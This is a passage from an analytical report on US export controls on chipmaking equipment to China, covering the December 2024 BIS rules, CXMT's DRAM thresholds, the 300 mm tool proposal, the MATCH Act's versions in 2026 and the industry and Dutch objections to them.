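The red flag on wafer bridges applies to a building "physically connected to a 'facility' where 'production' of 'advanced-node ICs' occurs". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still counts each building as a separate facility. But if the connection allows production across the buildings, the seller must treat them as one unless it can show that the destination makes no advanced chips. The seller should ask BIS for an advisory opinion to resolve the doubt.

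This reverses the burden of proof, because the bridge itself is now a reason for the seller to stop. The change does not cover two fabs on opposite sides of a street, or a seller that has no reason to know about the connection. It also relies heavily on advisory opinions, which BIS rarely publishes and generally decides without involving other agencies. Industry sources told CSIS that such opinions had contributed greatly to the expansion of legal tool exports to China in recent years.

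The package contained less guidance on tools that buyers move later. BIS explained that moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab the buyer had always intended it for is not a transfer within China. A change of user or use still counts as a transfer, but officials would have to find out about it.

### A licence exception for one mature fab

BIS also created a licence exception, "Restricted Fabrication Facility", that lets sellers keep shipping mature-node tools to a listed company's fab without an individual licence if the fab does not currently make advanced chips. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab is not using the tool for advanced chips. The exception does not cover advanced tools or many of the newly controlled tools that can be used at any node.

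At first, only XMC, a subsidiary of the NAND maker YMTC, qualified. BIS had listed it because of a significant risk that it would become involved in advanced production. CSIS called XMC Huawei's main partner for making HBM and doubted that the conditions would stop XMC from buying tools for older chips and converting them later. The reports would probably reveal a conversion sooner than the ordinary rules, which require no inspection or follow-up, but the tools would be in China by then.

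### Measuring DRAM instead of naming it

The DRAM maker CXMT shows how much a threshold's reach can depend on what a company calls its process. The 2022 rule covered DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. In *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), a ChinaTalk discussion recorded on the day of the December release, Patel said that CXMT had a 17 nm process, which broke the limit, and "simply relabeled it as 18.5-nanometer". He gave no measurements. Node names often differ from measured half-pitches, so CXMT may have recalculated the figure rather than just renamed the process.

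Under the 2023 rule, exporters had to calculate half-pitch from the area of a memory cell and a factor of 8, 6 or 4, depending on the cell's layout. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped half-pitch and instead counted DRAM as advanced if its cell area was below 0.0019 square micrometres or its density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

In a common layout, a cell occupies six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nm that is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres, so for this layout the new limit is close to the old one. A true 17 nm process gives 0.0017 and is covered, while a true 18.5 nm process gives 0.0021 and is not covered by the area test. The new limit also covers some more compact designs that the old one did not. For example, a cell that occupies four times the square of a 20 nm half-pitch has an area of only 0.0016 square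 micrometres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was trying to prevent workarounds, especially in making high-bandwidth memory, and was not trying to change the control's current effect. The density test also covers chips that stack DRAM vertically without shrinking the cells. These figures are from December 2024, and BIS later amended parts of the package.

CXMT stayed off the Entity List under the new definition, so sellers could keep supplying it with ordinary tools if they had good reason to believe that its memory cells were large enough to fall outside that definition. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report from DigiTimes Asia that Japan had argued forcefully against listing CXMT. Patel called the company Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer, and a report that CSIS quotes put its capacity at 200,000 wafers a month in 2024, up from 70,000 in 2022.

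### The verdicts of December 2024

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, gave the package a C+. Allen called it undeniably stronger than the 2023 revision but too late. He told Welch and Schneider that the new listings showed the government itself doubted end-use control. If supplying fabs that made advanced chips was already illegal, he reasoned, BIS needed to name them only because buyers had got around the controls.

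That reading of the fab listings is reasonable, but others are possible. Exporters had been asking BIS to name the fabs since 2022, and it had agreed in principle. Allen himself pointed out in the CSIS paper that a list helps the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have fewer staff to judge how a buyer will use a tool. Also, most of the 140 additions were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, so they are weak evidence about whether chipmakers had lied about their nodes.

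Patel objected that BIS had left out too many fabs. SMIC's original Beijing fab now faced a presumption of denial, but he said that the fabs SMIC had established since 2022 faced only the end-use controls, because SMIC claimed they would develop only 28 nm and above. He also said that more than half of Huawei's chipmaking entities remained unlisted. The Financial Times had reported that some of Huawei's plants were not yet operating, so it was unclear whether they would make advanced chips. Patel replied that fabs buy their equipment before they make any chips, so a government that waits to see the chips will be too late to block the equipment.

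He is right about the order of events, and that order is the best argument against waiting for proof. But it does not prove that SMIC's new fabs were for anything other than 28 nm. Patel also thought the package had not fully addressed the wafer bridge, and Allen said the new language applied only where a fab could definitely use equipment across buildings. The rule's text is stricter, because the seller has to disprove advanced production.

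Allen did not think the controls had failed. He said on ChinaTalk that SMIC lacked the equipment to make as many 7 nm chips as it wanted. According to CSIS, SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. If so, diversion had not supplied SMIC with all the equipment it needed. It is harder to say how much of the shortfall the end-use rule caused, because SMIC also had no EUV machines and, according to CSIS, had low yields.

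Delay had weakened both revisions. Allen estimated that Chinese firms had bought three to five years' worth of equipment in advance, and said that ASML's customers were struggling to install machines as fast as they received them. A licence requirement in December 2024 could do little about those tools beyond limiting their servicing and spare parts.

The table sets out what each revision did about the main routes by which a tool could reach advanced production.

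| Route | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of a mature node | More advanced tools needed a licence countrywide. Ordinary tools still depended on what the seller knew. | A mature fab's order for advanced tools became a red flag. Ordinary tools for an unlisted 28 nm fab still needed no licence. |
| Later upgrade or move | BIS relied on existing rules for transfers within China. | Requests to service altered tools became a red flag. Only XMC's suppliers had to report regularly on use. |
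| Connected building | Each building still counted separately. | Sellers had to treat connected fabs as one unless they could show that the destination made no advanced chips. |
| Affiliate or shell company | BIS promised more listings, but the tool rule itself added none. | BIS listed 140 organisations and added red flags for successor firms. CXMT and many Huawei-linked fabs stayed off the list. |

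## Proposals for countrywide controls and the dispute over them

In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and analysts in Washington proposed that officials stop basing controls on what a Chinese fab makes. They argued that the United States and its allies should refuse to sell any Chinese-owned fab a tool that can help produce advanced chips, even if the fab really does make 28 nm chips. The proposal that went furthest was the MATCH Act, which Congress was trying to add to its annual defence bill in early December 2026.

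### Every tool for 300 mm wafers

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended in October 2025 that BIS require a licence, with a presumption of denial, for any tool sent to China that can process 300 mm wafers, the largest in use. Fabs use these wafers widely for chips at around 90 nm and below, and exclusively for the more advanced generations, so the rule would cover every tool that could work on an advanced line.

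The committee argued that toolmakers could hardly design around such a rule, because a machine that can't take a 300 mm wafer is no use to an advanced fab. The existing countrywide list relies on technical details, so a toolmaker might avoid controls by offering an etcher with nineteen temperature elements instead of the listed twenty. The committee would allow exceptions only where a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantity.

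It also proposed that BIS extend its December 2024 list to the whole country, because the 300 mm test would miss some of the listed tools, which suit both mature and advanced nodes. For tools that remained legal, it proposed location tracking and inspections by the toolmakers.

The committee insisted on a presumption of denial because a licence requirement alone had stopped little. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned.

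McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, endorsed all of the committee's recommendations. A former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, he told Congress that listing companies could not keep pace with China's construction of new fabs. He said SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, publicly described as 28 nm projects, were pushing well below 28 nm. He referred to evidence for this but did not present it.

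The committee and McGuire also wanted to slow China's production of mature chips. McGuire cited a projection that China's share of these would rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. Limiting mature production would mean withholding tools even from a 28 nm fab that could be reliably shown not to divert them, which preventing diversion alone would not require.

### One lithography machine under four designs

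In 2025, neither American nor Dutch rules stopped a Chinese-owned company from buying ASML's NXT:1980i, an older DUV immersion machine, for a fab it declared to be 28 nm. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for this model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, after the Dutch government restricted the newer models.

One option is to restrict all of a named company's fabs. SMIC then could not buy the machine even for a genuine 28 nm line, so it would have no reason to lie about the node. A company that was not named could still buy it, and officials would have to work out whether that company was independent or a front for a named one.

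A countrywide ban on listed tools avoids this problem. If immersion machines are on the list, selling one to any fab in the country is illegal, including a fab that really does make only 28 nm chips. But the ban does not cover an etcher in the same order unless etchers are also listed.

The 300 mm test would control tools according to what they can produce, using wafer size as a rough measure. It would stop both the lithography machine and the etcher, but also tools for a 65 nm fab that is under no suspicion. This makes it the most reliable design against diversion and the one that would most restrict ordinary trade.

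Limits on components and servicing can affect machines already in China. McGuire said advanced tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American firms make, which gives the United States a way to block foreign machines. He also thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers, but might maintain its 7 nm production for the foreseeable future with their help. However, withdrawing ASML's engineers would make misuse harder to notice, as with the American engineers withdrawn after October 2022.

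### Hua Hong, one plant at a time

BIS can also address gaps in the rule without amending it, by sending toolmakers "is-informed" letters telling them that certain shipments to a particular customer need a licence. A toolmaker that receives one can no longer rely on what the buyer says. BIS reportedly sent such letters in 2026 to stop tool shipments to particular plants of SMIC's rival Hua Hong.

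Earlier warnings included the 2021 plan to take what appears to be a Hua Hong fab from 28 nm to 14 nm. In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that Huali, the Hua Hong company that runs the fab, was developing a 7 nm FinFET process and was not on the Entity List. Chinese buyers could keep ordering tools while officials decided whether the 2021 plan was serious. BIS was not necessarily five years late, though, because a plan did not mean that production had begun.

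BIS can issue letters quickly, and they don't affect the group's genuine mature fabs. But they bind only the companies that receive them and don't cover foreign tools outside US jurisdiction. The group could also order its next tools for another plant, and BIS would have to start again.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The bill combines restrictions on named companies, a countrywide tool list, and limits on components and servicing. It has no 300 mm test. For other tools, the test is whether China or another "country of concern" already makes something comparable in high volume.

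The bill's countrywide list would include, at a minimum, all DUV immersion machines, cryogenic etchers (which etch at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition tools, and tools for making vertical connections through silicon. Coverage would not depend on overlay or other measures of performance, so the list would include the NXT:1980i. It would also include BIS's December 2024 category of tools for both mature and advanced nodes, except for any items that officials exempted.

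For some buyers, the bill goes beyond the list and covers practically any item the United States can claim jurisdiction over. Those buyers include any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and every fab of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong, whatever it makes. They also include Chinese toolmakers, affiliates, joint-venture partners and companies with a joint research agreement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers said this would keep the five chipmakers from buying equipment for older facilities and later moving it to more advanced ones, which is almost exactly the complaint about the legacy fab loophole.

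The broad definition of servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. Servicing at the covered fabs would need a licence, which officials would refuse. Existing fabs in China that remain foreign-owned would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If they did not, US officials would have to impose the controls on the allies' companies by either claiming jurisdiction over the machines or restricting the American components inside them. Any US content, or a single chip made with American technology, would be enough to claim jurisdiction. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. ChinaTalk said the most important part of the act was getting allies to match the controls, and called the servicing clause critical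 to it. It also said no future president could unilaterally undo the controls, although the House bill would expire after five years.

The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), has no expiry date and is more precise about Chinese competition. A tool would escape the ban only if countries of concern could meet 75 percent of their own demand for it and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the version made there. This standard is demanding enough that a Chinese etcher could be good enough for SMIC and still fail it. Officials would also have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with an ally before imposing controls on its companies.

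### The version for the defence bill

Baumgartner soon narrowed the House text. In April he offered the Foreign Affairs Committee a substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong and gave allies 240 days. In June he offered much the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

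| | House bill, April 2026 | Amendment for the defence bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countrywide tools, at a minimum | DUV immersion machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and presumptively most tools BIS had listed for either node | DUV immersion machines, and tools already on BIS's countrywide list |
| Named chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US rules already restricted them on 1 January 2026 |
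| Licence applications | Denied | Presumed denied |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that removing cryogenic etchers left DUV lithography as the only countrywide prohibition. More precisely, it is the only new one, because the other tools on the June list already needed a licence for all of China. The June text also appears to cover immersion machines regardless of their overlay, because it uses BIS's entry for older machines but sets aside one of the technical limits.

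Either version would therefore block the sale of an NXT:1980i to a 28 nm fab. The first would probably also block the sale of an ordinary etcher to an unlisted company's 28 nm fab, but the second probably would not, unless officials later added etchers to the list. This is a problem for closing the original loophole, because the unanswered question about SMIC was whether it had diverted etching, deposition and measuring tools. The better argument for the June list is that China would find immersion machines hardest to replace.

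The wording on companies is also narrower. It covers a facility "of any entity" in the group "that is restricted" by US controls, but "that is restricted" could describe either the company or the individual fab. If it describes the fab, SMIC's declared 28 nm plants might stay outside the company rule.

The longer deadline gives Chinese firms more time to stock up. According to McGuire, they bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. At the 2024 rate, they could buy about 74 more in the 300 days that the June text allows, including its extension. That is about five times as many as SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC's first 7 nm fab to have.

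By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep strengthened chip controls in the final version. On 25 November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported that Congress was still negotiating the MATCH Act's wording (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026).

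The act was still not law on 5 December. That day, the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) wrote in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was trying to add it to the defence bill and expected a final vote before the year-end recess. The article gave a 150-day deadline for allies, as in the original bills, so the deadline may have been one of the points still unsettled.

### Lost sales

Toolmakers would lose a lot of business under countrywide controls. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) in 2024, according to figures the House Select Committee on the CCP collected from the companies. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of their revenue. A 300 mm rule would put most of these sales at risk, while the June version of the MATCH Act would mainly affect lithography, which the American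 companies do not sell.

ASML has the most to lose from the bill. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. 葉 reported a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut ASML's projected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The first figure is an upper limit and the second a forecast, so they do not necessarily conflict.

The committee replied that some toolmakers had acknowledged that they did not need China for long-term growth. ASML's recent figures partly support this, as China's share of its sales fell from 36 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in 2026. But a company can still lose billions in the meantime, and the committee did recommend government support for the industry.

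American toolmakers also complain that foreign competitors take over Chinese customers that American firms cannot freely supply. McGuire cited the committee's finding that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from such customers between 2022 and 2024. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. The MATCH Act would partly address the complaint, because foreign competitors could no longer take over these customers if allies had to match the American rules.

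### Faster Chinese substitution

ASML has also repeatedly called the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up China's development of its own tools, according to 快科技. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML or Lam has little reason to use an inferior local machine, but if a ban leaves it no choice, it will buy the local one and help the supplier improve it.

The House Select Committee on the CCP replied that China was already trying as hard as it could to build its own chipmaking tools. A Chinese government roadmap from 2015, years before the broad controls, set targets of domestic DUV immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The committee estimated that the state's main chip investment fund had raised about $100 billion over three rounds, and suspected that Chinese toolmakers could not make good use of more money.

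This answer is good on money but weaker on customers. The committee argued that fewer new Chinese fabs would mean fewer buyers for Chinese tools. Yet the remaining fabs would have to buy Chinese tools, and a new toolmaker needs customers most of all. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. The controls may have contributed to that rise, but so may the subsidies, and the figures don't show how much of it came from either.

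The objection is also stronger for some tools than for others. China's toolmakers have made most of their gains outside lithography, and the committee found in 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. Tom's Hardware wrote that nobody had confirmed that the immersion scanner from SMEE, China's main lithography company, was being used in production. A ban on immersion machines would therefore probably stay effective for some years. A ban on all 300 mm tools, however, would give Chinese makers of etchers and cleaning equipment a protected market that they could serve much sooner.

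### Harm to the supply of ordinary chips

The new proposals would remove most of the protection that BIS gave mature fabs in 2022 to preserve the supply of ordinary chips. Refusing to sell China new machines would slow the growth of its mature production, and foreign buyers could perhaps make up the shortfall elsewhere over several years. Refusing to service existing machines would reduce current output, and the original MATCH Act would apply this restriction to every SMIC and Hua Hong fab, including those that make nothing advanced.

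Supporters reply that the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs would protect some of the supply, and that dependence on China is itself a danger. McGuire warned that if the world came to rely on China for any type of chip, China could disrupt supply chains and hold the technology industry hostage. He may be right about the long run, but the more the world depends on Chinese chips, the more harm a sudden loss of servicing would do. The June text reduces this risk because it covers fewer mature fabs and lets officials approve exceptions.

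### Dutch and European opposition

The Dutch government objects to the act both on principle and for ASML's sake. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). His foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some wanted European measures to protect ASML.

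Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should settle export controls through discussion rather than impose them on one another. A senior European official told reporters that when the EU raised the matter, the White House answered only that Congress was acting on its own. China has an interest in the dispute, and the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online presented the Dutch and European statements as a backlash against American "long-arm jurisdiction".

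Supporters of the act reply that the United States has already tried negotiation, which McGuire said had not closed the gaps after many years. He proposed applying American rules to allied companies first and exempting each country once it adopted matching rules, as Washington had done with its controls on Russia in 2022. The MATCH Act is milder than his proposal because it gives allies several months to act under their own laws, but they still have little real choice, since the United States will impose its rules if they miss the deadline.

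The United States could probably force ASML to comply, because its machines depend heavily on American parts. Enforcing the rules would be harder without Dutch help, because BIS would need to check the immersion machines already in China. ASML's engineers and the Dutch licensing office know far more than BIS does about where the immersion machines are and how they are used.
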